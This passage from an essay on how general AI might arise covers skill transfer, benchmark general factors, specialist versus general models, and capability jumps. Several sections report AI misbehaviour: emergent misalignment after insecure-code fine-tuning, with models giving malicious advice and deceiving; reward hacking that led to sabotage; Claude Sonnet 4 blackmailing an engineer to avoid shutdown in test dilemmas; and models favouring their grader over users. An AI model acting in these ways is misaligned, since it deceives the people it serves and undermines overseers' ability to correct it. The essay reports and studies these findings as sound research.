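The science column makes the transfer look larger than it is. Each copy started at around 10% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. A model that scores below that is probably failing to give usable answers. The copy trained on maths reached 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so it may have learned no science.

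Training a model on a second subject can also make it worse at the first. When Yang and colleagues trained a copy on science and then maths, it scored 25% in science, compared with 38% for a copy trained only on science. A copy trained on maths and then science scored 41% in science.

These models were small and had little practice, and larger ones might transfer more. But the results suggest that narrow training extends a model's abilities mostly to tasks that its broad training text already covered.

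### Bad habits that spread, and good ones

The most surprising cases of transfer involve conduct rather than skill. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and said that humans should be enslaved, though none of this relates to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen models. Researchers call it emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions or interests of the people it should serve.

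Anthropic researchers later got a similar result from reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their models learned to cheat in real training environments for coding, then went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. But when Britain's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, the models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned.

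Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour caused by narrow fine-tuning was broad but varied from question to question. The model's internal activity before the fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would get bad answers. The narrow training seems to push the model in a certain direction, and the model's existing structure seems to determine where that push has an effect.

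Training a model to behave well in one domain can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the same training for 95% of the computation. For the remaining 5%, one continued its usual training, and the other was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution in conversations about health. The second model did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code. A version with practice from many domains scored higher than its counterpart on 44 of 53 tests and significantly lower on three. Its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

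Narrow training can have this broad effect without giving the model any new ability. A model trained on thousands of novels can already write like a villain or a careful doctor. In the leading explanation, as Jagadeesh and colleagues describe it, training on narrow misbehaviour selects a harmful persona, which then shapes the model's behaviour across all tasks. Selecting a persona the model can already adopt takes far less learning than acquiring a new skill such as chemistry.

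Lessons about conduct do not always carry over either. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well (30 million tokens) reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the ethics of the situation, and to 1% with about 85 million tokens of such examples.

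Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of very different training data, conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The model trained on this advice also did best overall on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on cases like the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on the audit, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

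The advice worked more because of its quality than its subject. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%, even though the dilemmas were the same.

A set of examples rarely determines what lesson a model will draw. Examples of a model refusing to blackmail anyone in stories about shutdown could teach it to behave ethically, or only to avoid blackmail in such stories. A model that learns the narrower lesson has nothing to carry to other situations. Examples that include reasons favour the broader lesson. The lesson also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both identical fine-tuning,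 and the models ended up with different values. It is therefore hard to say how far a narrow lesson will spread without knowing what the model had learned before.

### Why variety might favour general strategies

In one well-known experiment, a game-playing program was supposed to learn to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of a system that does the right thing for the wrong reason. If the designers had put the coin in a different place on each level, running right would usually have failed, and looking for the coin would have worked every time.

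A single model trained on many narrow tasks may also learn strategies that carry over to others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that.

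Simple arithmetic helps explain the prediction. Suppose a model has 1,000 practice attempts, and each environment has a trick that works only there. With one environment, training can reinforce its trick 1,000 times. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, training can reinforce each trick at most 10 times, but it can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere up to 1,000 times. The general strategy could therefore become dominant even if it is rare at first and slightly worse than each trick in its own environment. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking was before training, the more varied the training had to be for it to become dominant.

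There is little evidence from real models. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run and taught each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more, as one would expect if training had made them seek reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Neither experiment tested the prediction directly, because neither varied the number of environments while keeping everything else the same.

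If the prediction is right, a company could keep adding narrow tasks to its training, each for an ordinary commercial reason, until the easiest way for the model to do well at all of them was to use a general method. General ability would then come from narrow tasks without anyone connecting separate specialist systems. But a general strategy doesn't guarantee the skill to carry it out. A model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards will recognise that a chemistry task requires a working synthesis, but may still be unable to produce one.

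### The general factor across benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as maths and general knowledge, so the subject of the test made little difference.

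Psychologists found the same pattern in people long ago and summarised it as a general factor, often called *g*. To compute one for AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then rescale the columns so that all have the same average and the same spread. A method called principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the columns that separates the models most. If one such sum captures most of the variation in the table, a single number per model predicts most of its scores. When every pair of $k$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, and $r$ isn't negative, the share of variation captured is

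$$\text{share}=\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With five unrelated benchmarks, the share is 20%, which is no more than any one column contributes. With correlations of 0.875, it is 90%.

Studies of AI models have found a general factor that accounts for most of the variation in their performance across tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one that accounted for 66% of the variation among 591 models, compared with 40–50% in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90%, though for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

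These numbers don't prove that AI models have a general ability which improves everything at once, because they compare different models instead of following what happens inside one model as it learns. In the same way, adding a cheese to a shop's range doesn't add a screw, even though shops with more kinds of cheese also tend to stock more kinds of screw because they are bigger.

A large general factor can arise without any transfer between skills. Suppose a language model's skills were entirely separate, so that learning maths never helped with law. A company with more computing power and more text would still build a model that was better at both. If these resources accounted for three-quarters of the variation in scores on each of five benchmarks, and independent luck on each accounted for the rest, every pair of benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.75 and the general factor would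 account for 80% of the total variation. Companies also train on many of the same web pages and copy each other's methods, so their models tend to acquire the same skills in the same order.

Correlations between benchmarks also rise when the results span many years. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so these benchmarks will correlate with nearly everything. The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many measure the same thing, and Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" partly for this reason. They would expect AGI to do well on spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

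In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single general factor fits 39 benchmarks well. The remaining variation reflects the choices of particular companies, and the main pattern in it is named after Anthropic's Claude models. Results on tests of conduct are much less correlated than results on tests of ability. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between alignment tests across OpenAI's models, and the first component accounted for 28% of the variation. More computing power seems to improve most skills together, but it doesn't improve honesty, caution and fairness equally.

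The general factor is useful for forecasting, since a buyer can predict a lot about a model's other scores from one score. But it can't show whether practice at one task improves performance on another. Researchers can learn that only from experiments that change the training.

### Tasks that no program can mark

Nearly all the skills in these experiments are verifiable, meaning a program can check the answer. The work in many jobs can't be checked this way. No program can determine whether a research question was worth asking, or whether a manager handled a quarrel well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite as evidence the July test in which reviewers rejected both of the agents' research papers.

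Developers have put enormous effort into making models better at maths and programming. If skills carried over freely, the same models should also have become better at judging research, and the gap between these abilities should not be growing. The fact that it is growing suggests that skills transfer weakly, or at least slowly, from verifiable to open-ended work.

That inference has some weaknesses. Open-ended work may be improving fast from a low level, and there is no common scale for comparing a rejected paper with a proof. A single test also can't show a trend, which is presumably why Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with newer models.

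Developers can also train directly on some tasks that have no single correct answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this with conversations, attaching to each a list of what a good reply should do and avoid. If developers can write good enough lists for research or management, they won't have to rely on transfer to those domains. But people would then be extending the system's range one domain at a time, and less of its breadth would come from skills carrying over from other tasks.

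### An experiment that could settle it

The existing experiments can't separate new ability from old knowledge, because they start with models already trained on text about almost everything. Yang and colleagues, for example, had no control over Qwen's original training text. A decisive experiment would need a subject that was certainly absent from the model's training text. Removing all chemistry from web text would be nearly impossible, so researchers would do better to invent a subject, such as a legal code for an imaginary country with its own concepts and hundreds of decided cases.

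They would then take identical copies of one model and give each the same amount of reinforcement learning, spread over 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 kinds of narrow task. Another copy would learn only how to format its answers, to rule out the false transfer that affects many current results. All the copies would then study the imaginary legal code, and the researchers would count how many cases each needed before it could decide new ones correctly. Each copy would also do an open-ended task, such as drafting a reform of the code, and lawyers would mark the drafts without knowing which copy had written them.

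If the copy trained on 1,000 tasks needed a tenth as many cases as the copy that had learned only formatting, and the number kept falling as the variety of tasks grew, narrow training would be making the model a more efficient learner, not just broadening its skills. If all the copies needed about the same number, narrow practice would only be drawing out abilities the model already had. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models of several sizes, because a small model might show no transfer where a large one did. If practice helped only with subjects close to the training tasks, they could measure how similar a subject must be for a skill to carry over, and use that to estimate how many narrow tasks it would take to cover everything people do.

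## Whether specialised or general systems win in practice

Companies and hospitals already have to choose between systems built for one job and systems built for many, and their choices affect which routes to AGI remain viable. If specialised systems stay cheaper and better, customers will keep buying them, and general ability would have to come from combining them. If general systems overtake them, work on narrow systems will contribute to general ones, whose developers can reuse its data, tests and training methods. A team building a medical model might then mostly help to improve a general one.

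### Why specialists should be cheaper and better

Drexler's economic argument is that customers pay for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single job requires every ability. He thinks military and economic competition will push people to develop such services, but that neither kind of competition requires an all-purpose agent. Optimising a system for a bounded task should even make it narrower, because modelling anything unrelated to the task wastes resources.

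Drexler intends the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" to mean the same as the "general" in AGI, and the services include agents and the coordination of other services. By definition, then, the services cover anything useful that a general agent could do. The definition doesn't settle whether customers would get this more cheaply from many specialised products or from one model. Drexler also expects people to build AGI agents anyway unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to.

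Tomašev and colleagues think the most capable models cost too much for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a customised specialist model might still cost slightly less. They therefore expect much of the progress to come from better routing of tasks between models.

Whether a specialist is worth building depends on how often people need it. Suppose a general model costs $g$ per task, and a specialist costs $s$ per task once somebody has spent $F$ on building it. The specialist becomes cheaper overall after

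$$n=\frac{F}{g-s}$$

tasks. If the general model costs 10 cents per task, the specialist costs 1 cent and building it costs $90,000, the specialist pays for itself after a million tasks. An insurer that processes five million claims a year should build one, but a museum with two thousand old letters to transcribe should use the general model. If the general model's price then falls to 2 cents, the specialist needs nine million tasks to pay for itself. That would take the insurer almost two years, and by then the specialist might be out of date.

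By this reasoning, specialised models suit common tasks and general models suit the many rare ones. A router can combine them. If it sends 90% of tasks to specialised models at one cent each and the rest to a general model at ten cents each, the average cost is 1.9 cents per task, though the customer still needs the general model.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists should also perform better. A system that uses all its capacity for one task can usually beat a system of the same size that divides its capacity among many, and tasks learned together can interfere with each other. They expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts of its own. Some large models already do something like this by sending each input through a different subset of their parameters.

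They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning algorithm is best for every problem. This is weaker support, because the theorem is about average performance over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about have a lot in common, so a single learner could still do well at all of them.

The argument about capacity is sound when the two systems have equal resources. Voss, who predicted in Towards Data Science that dedicated systems would always win, also assumed an equally powerful rival. But resources are rarely equal. If a general project has 1,000 times the computing power of a medical one and devotes 1% of it to medicine, it still uses ten times as much on medicine as the specialist does.

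### Gwern's argument for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with Drexler about what the market will favour. A tool AI answers questions and leaves people to act on the answers, whereas an agent AI takes actions on its own. Gwern expects agents to win because they are more useful and better at learning.

AI systems that act without human approval are more useful partly because people are slow. By Amdahl's law, the time a person spends approving each trade limits how fast a trading system can become. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on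 the wrong square.

Less obviously, an agent can learn from fewer examples because it can choose them, and some examples are far more informative than others. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material cracks. To find the answer to within a degree, it needs on the order of a thousand results if the test temperatures are random, but only ten if it can choose each test, because it can start at 500 degrees and keep halving the range. Acting helped AlphaGo in a similar way, because it could play against itself and explore positions that no human game contained.

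Gwern adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool. However, agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

However, a system that can act may still be narrow. AlphaGo acts and learns from the results, but it can only play Go. Gwern's argument favours broad systems only with the further claim that an agent gains from controlling more and more of its own work, such as its training data, software tools and network design. Gwern imagines a company whose central AI designs a network for each customer's task and applies what it learns from one task to the next. This looks a lot like Drexler's development service. The two writers disagree about whether people will prefer agents, but both leave room for a broad system that produces narrow ones.

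### How general models overtook specialists in mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, pre-university students attempt six very hard problems worth seven points each. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024) describes how two of the company's specialised systems performed on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from each proof that passed. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a program for geometrical deduction. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of 4.5 hours.

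A year later, an advanced version of DeepMind's general model, Gemini, scored 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit. An experimental OpenAI model also solved five of the six problems. Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying it did so "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". The South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* describes both systems as general-purpose reasoning models.

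But both had received a lot of special preparation. DeepMind gave Gemini extra reinforcement learning on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, three OpenAI researchers had bet a few months earlier that they could use Olympiad problems to train a model to think on its own for hours. Publicly available general models did much worse. Gizmodo reports that researchers tested three such models, and none scored above 13 points, while a bronze medal required 19.

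Breadth alone was therefore not enough in 2025. The specialised systems of 2024 weren't purely narrow either, because AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and a version of Gemini translated about a million practice problems for it. The comparison also wasn't controlled, since the exams were different. And because Gemini could explore many solutions at once, the time limit is a poor measure of how much computing power it used. But by 2025 a general model with some extra training could work without human translators or a formal language.

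The Olympiad can no longer distinguish between the best systems. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks in 2026, a score only seven of the 666 human contestants matched. The investor Deedy Das tried the same problems on four other models, including one from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics. All four scored 42 out of 42, so the specialist did no better than the general models.

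Research problems are a harder test. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this maximum grows only very slightly faster than $n$. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's method gives arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

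The proof relies on algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers. Few people expected that field to help with this problem. Broad training was probably an advantage, because a system trained only on geometry, like AlphaGeometry 2, would have had no number theory to draw on.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several proof-checking programs. In mathematics, general models have gone far beyond what the specialised systems of 2024 achieved.

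### Medical models against general ones

Medicine looks like a good field for specialised systems because it has its own vocabulary and a huge technical literature. Developers have made many medical language models by training general models further on medical text. Comparing each medical model with the general model it came from is the fairest test of whether the extra training helps.

*CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions that asked models to critically judge biomedical research articles, given the full text. The researchers expected the medical models to do better, but some pairs, such as MedGemma and Gemma 3, had similar scores, and in several cases the general model was ahead. Only one pair differed by a statistically significant amount. The task was hard for these small models, and one medical model, II-Medical-8B, chose exactly the right set of answers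 on only 13% of the questions. Medical training may still have helped, but any benefit was too small or inconsistent to show up clearly.

A hospital would want to compare medical models with the best general models, which are usually much larger. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), several leading general models outperformed even the strongest medical ones on psychiatric tasks. The researchers thought the general models were more coherent and adaptable, and better at open-ended reasoning. Their size may account for much of this, but the reason for the advantage matters little to a hospital choosing a product.

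Specialist models can also fail just outside their subject. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general and specialist models that interpret medical images, and found that the specialists had trouble with rare types of image. It concluded that large general models trained to reason may be a better basis for clinical systems than smaller medical models. The general models might have had an unfair advantage, because their training data, which developers only partly disclose, could have included some of the test images.

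Exam-style tests are also a poor measure of how well models do clinical work. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in everyday practice. All these results come from 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since. The medical models were also closely related to the general ones, so the studies provide little evidence about specialised systems with a completely different design.

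### Where specialists have kept their lead

Specialised systems with their own designs have done better. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, reached a new level of accuracy in 2021 with an architecture and training made for that task. Goldfeder and colleagues use it as their main example, but they did not test a general system and argue only from theory that one would do worse. In 2025, dedicated chess programs were still far stronger than language models playing without tools. Driverless taxis run on systems developed for driving, and the best AI weather forecasts have come from models trained on weather records.

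These four domains have less in common than one might expect.

| Domain | What the system has to handle | Time limit | Source of practice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Sequences of amino acids and positions of atoms | Loose | Structures that laboratories have measured |
| Weather | Temperature, wind and pressure across the globe | Hours | Decades of records |
| Chess | Positions and moves | Seconds to minutes | Exact rules and unlimited self-play |
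| Driving | Video and other sensor data | Fractions of a second | Recorded journeys and imperfect simulators |

Only chess has an exact simulator, and exact checking doesn't keep specialised systems ahead for long anyway, because developers can use the same checker to train a general model, as they have done in mathematics. Specialised systems seem to get a bigger advantage from data that is unlike text. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 weather model, predicts 227 quantities at each of about a million points on the globe, at six-hour intervals over ten days. It produces these more than nine billion numbers in about a minute. A language model that wrote one number per token, at 100 tokens a second, would need about three years.

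Response speed matters most in driving. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres every second, so it would travel 280 metres while a model reasoned for ten seconds. Faster computers will shorten this delay, but a small model that handles only driving would also run faster on them.

Mathematics suits general models because most of it is written down and a proof doesn't have to be found quickly. The same is true of much office work, so general models are more likely to take over law or accounting than weather forecasting. This is a reason to expect specialised systems to keep their lead for longer in some domains, but general models may still catch up. Developers already train them on images and sound, and could add other kinds of data.

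### General models with specialist tools

A general model doesn't have to beat a specialised system if it can use one. A language model that can run a chess program can play as well as that program, and one that can request a forecast doesn't need to calculate the weather itself. The Riemann proof also depended on a narrow tool. Anthropic's models wrote the argument, and Lean's proof checkers, which can't judge which theorems are interesting, verified every step. AlphaProof had also used Lean two years earlier.

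In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested HetMedAgent, a medical system that combines the findings of general language models and specialist models. It accounts for conflicts between the findings and brings in a clinician when its uncertainty is too high. On three clinical decision-making tasks, general and specialist models together did significantly better than either kind alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that specialist models remain irreplaceable for analysing particular types of medical data.

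Better general models could even increase the number of specialists. If a coding agent could build the insurer's claims model for $900 instead of $90,000, the specialist would pay for itself after 10,000 tasks instead of a million, at the original prices. Thousands of kinds of task that are now too rare to justify a specialist would then be common enough, as Drexler and Tomašev and colleagues expect, although a general model would be building those specialists.

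Such a combination resembles a patchwork AGI, but the general model contributes far more than the other parts. It could still write contracts, prove theorems and build another chess program if the existing one were removed. The chess program, the proof checker and the weather model could do no more together than separately without the general model.

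## Whether general ability arrives by steps or by a jump

In mathematics, AI went from just missing an Olympiad gold medal in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Progress that fast could come from a jump or from many small steps taken quickly. The difference matters because small steps would give people weaker systems to study before the strong ones arrive. The likelihood of a jump depends partly on how the parts of an ability combine.

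### Sums and chains

Tomasik imagines an economy with 100 equally important parts. In one year, a single part grows by 10,000%, to 101 times its old size, while the others grow by 2%. The economy grows by a factor of

$$0.01\times101+0.99\times1.02\approx2$$

A hundredfold breakthrough in one part therefore only doubles the whole. Tomasik expects the abilities of intelligent systems to grow in a similar way.

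But some tasks fail if any single step fails. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a system gets each one right with probability $r$, independently of the others. It completes the task with probability $r^{20}$. At 90% reliability per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. So an improvement that looks modest in tests of single steps can turn a system that usually fails the whole task into a useful one.

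Performance on a task with many steps can also improve suddenly when a system gets better at its one weak step. If a system is 99% reliable at 19 of 20 steps but only 5% reliable at the other, it completes the task 4% of the time. Raising the weak step to 99% increases that to 82%. People who think current AI lacks one crucial ability, such as continual learning, could expect a jump for this reason. However, a person could do the weak step in the meantime, and the system would then already be useful about 83% of the time.

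One new skill can also make every step more reliable. If a system that is 90% reliable per step learns to notice and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, its reliability per step rises to 99%. Self-checking affects every other skill, so Tomasik's sum would greatly understate its value.

Which model fits general intelligence depends on what "general" means. Breadth is closer to a sum, because a system that can do 500 kinds of job is broader than one that can do 400, even if both fail at everything else. Each job may be a chain, but the chains become reliable at different times, so the total can still rise smoothly. Learning an unfamiliar job without help is closer to a chain. The learner has to work out what the job requires, find a way to practise, notice mistakes and remember the corrections, and excelling at three of these doesn't make up for being unable to do the fourth.

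The evidence on AI agents favours the chain for long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to have the knowledge and skill for single steps but struggled more to string them together. But a chain doesn't make a jump inevitable, because the reliability of each step may improve slowly.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Past technologies give some idea of how often jumps happen. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts searched for sudden advances and measured each one by how many years early it came. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

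The researchers examined 38 trends and found jumps equal to more than ten years of expected progress in 20 of them. Fifteen trends had at least one jump of 100 years or more. But many of these trends had been too irregular to show what progress to expect. Only ten events caused a jump of at least 100 years that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

Nuclear weapons were one of the most extreme cases. Their energy per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend for earlier explosives, but their energy per dollar was not clearly ahead. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its trend.

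The trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* each had, on average, about one large, clear jump per thousand years. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this rate is a loose upper bound for similar technologies. AI Impacts also warns that much of the data is somewhat unreliable and that the methods required many judgements.

One such judgement is which curve to extend. The Great Eastern, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which steepens faster than an exponential.

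In the LessWrong post *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere used a different sample, of 50 technologies, and estimated that between 8% and 24% had shown a big jump. Sempere objected that arguments about AI often use a much lower figure, 5%. Someone from AI Impacts replied that three of the cases both had studied did contain large, clear jumps. But some entries, such as robotics, were whole categories, and one jump in robotics doesn't mean jumps are common among the many technologies in that category.

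The results from the two samples differ less than the argument implies. AI Impacts found a large, clear jump in 32% of its trends, which is above Sempere's range. The figures look low only for a particular year, and Sempere put the yearly chance at about 1% even for a technology that shows a jump at some point. A person can consistently believe that many technologies jump at least once and that AI probably won't jump next year.

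Two of the AI Impacts cases were about AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep-learning boom in computer vision, but the researchers could compare it with only two years of earlier results. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also mentions AlphaZero as a possible jump in how many games one system could learn. The group hadn't investigated that claim, and didn't know whether anyone had been trying to improve on that measure before.

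That page also considers whether AGI is special because intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and large jumps were still rare. This is a fair reply to arguments from simplicity alone, but a weaker one to Byrnes, who expects the algorithm to be both simple and extraordinarily valuable.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

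Language models provide more direct evidence. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full version got 80%.

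Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo challenged this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Marking a sum as simply right or wrong turns it into a chain, because every digit has to be correct. For a ten-digit answer, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
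|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

The number of correct digits rises steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the effect stronger, because a model with a 0.6% chance of answering each question correctly will probably score zero on 50 questions, the same as a model with no ability.

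When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how much of each answer would have to change to be correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a similarly strict measure.

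Wei replied that strict marking is often appropriate. Someone who asks for the sum of 15 and 23 wants 38, and has no use for a model whose wrong answers get closer to it. On this view, the underlying skill can grow smoothly without becoming steadily more useful.

Later work suggests that scoring methods don't fully explain some jumps in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss on next-word prediction instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. This happened even with measures that gave partial credit.

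Even a real jump in performance can have gradual causes inside the model. An example is grokking, which Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 in a small network learning a kind of clock arithmetic. For a long time the network did well only on the sums it had been trained on, then it suddenly became good at new ones. The researchers examined its parameters and found that the mechanism for solving new sums had been growing steadily well before the scores changed. They could track this growth because they had worked out what the mechanism was, but nobody knows what to look for in the case of general intelligence.

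Average progress can be predictable even when particular abilities are not. Forecasts made before training are a stricter test of predictability than explanations found afterwards. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI says it predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most a thousandth of the computing power. But on one reasoning test, where larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

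### How long a task AI can complete

METR's measure of progress changes more gradually than a pass mark on one kind of problem. The researchers time skilled people on software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI agent, and estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people.

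The chain model helps explain why this measure might grow exponentially. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5%, that rises to about 138 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so if errors fall at a steady percentage rate, the horizon grows exponentially. But real mistakes aren't independent. METR reports that on tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so some tasks must contain steps it couldn't do at all.

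In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days so far that year. Greenblatt had thought much larger training runs might bring a big jump, but saw none. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. The trend seems to have steepened, with each step coming sooner than the last.

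Even so, the steps have surprised people who follow them closely. In January 2026, when the record horizon was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor and reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt "much too conservative".

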